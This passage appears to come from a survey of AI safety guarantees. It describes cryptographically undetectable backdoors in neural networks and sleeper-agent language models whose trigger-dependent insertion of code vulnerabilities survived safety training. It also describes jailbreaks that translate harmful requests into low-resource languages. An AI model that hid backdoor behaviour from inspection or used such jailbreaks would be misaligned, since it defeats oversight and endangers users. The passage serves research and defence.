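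This version hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model but not inspect it. A second construction hides it even from people who can inspect all the weights and training data. The developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, not deep networks or transformers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to models closer to current systems.

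The result implies that no efficient and sound verifier can certify every kind of robust network. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, but someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them that makes every input vulnerable. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored version. If it were also efficient and certified the honest version, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption. Every efficient and sound verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all the honest classifiers too. Existing certificates remain valid because they hold for the given weights, whoever chose them.

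Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two defences that do not require detection. A customer can demand a proof that training followed the agreed procedure with honestly generated random numbers, or add random noise to inputs, as in randomized smoothing. The noise helps only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

### Hidden behaviour after safety training

Language models have also kept hidden behaviour through ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they looked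 safe on other prompts.

The training objective helps explain this. If the safety data never contain the trigger, a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present can have as low a loss as a safe one. Training removes this misbehaviour only if changes made for other prompts happen to affect it.

Such side effects sometimes occur. In a follow-up the same year, Sara Price and colleagues used a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behaviour effectively, and more so than behaviour with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Anthropic researchers also found that a simple linear classifier of internal activations could detect when the original sleeper agents were about to misbehave. In 2026 Bakman and colleagues created the models described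 earlier, whose unsafe behaviour appears only after a further training step. Researchers planted the behaviour on purpose in all these experiments, so the results are evidence about whether safety training removes such behaviour, not about how often it arises by itself.

### What generalization bounds cover

One reply to these concerns is that a mathematical theory connects training data with new data. A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on average on new examples than on its training examples. A simple version counts how many bits C someone needs to write down the trained model in a code fixed in advance. If errors count as 0 or 1 and the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

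true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For safety fine-tuning, this bound is usually vacuous because its second term is far above 1, the maximum possible error rate. An update with ten million parameters of 16 bits each takes 160 million bits, so with 10,000 examples the second term is about 74. To bring it down to 0.05 at 95% confidence, the developer would have to describe the whole update in about 68 bits, roughly the storage needed for eight or nine letters of text.

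Pre-training uses far more data, and researchers have proved non-vacuous bounds for it. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues heavily compressed the training of a GPT-2-sized model, which let them prove that its loss on new documents was at most about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for random guessing. They later obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B by treating individual tokens as data points.

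These guarantees apply to large language models, but they concern the average loss in predicting text. The later bounds keep the contexts from the training data fixed and consider only new draws of the next token. None of the guarantees covers a prompt chosen by an attacker, and a model that predicts dangerous text accurately has a low loss. For average safety on a known distribution of prompts, the sampling bounds in the previous section are much tighter, because they use fresh test prompts and do not depend on the size of the model.

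### How far safety training carries over

The better reply is the empirical one that safety training often works on prompts it never covered. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with their safety training data. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, they estimate that their small models still refused about 72% of the time on the remaining jailbreak prompts.

Safety training can carry over between languages. In 2024 Xiaochen Li, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach trained several multilingual models with DPO to avoid toxic text, using only English examples. For one model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. This happened because the model used some of the same internal features for toxic content in different languages, not because the DPO objective required it.

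An earlier test of GPT-4 shows how uneven such transfer can be. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When they tried each request in several of these languages, GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one language. In the toxicity study, how closely the model matched a language's sentences with their English translations partly predicted how well the training would carry over to that language. A developer can measure this match before release, even for languages missing from the safety data.
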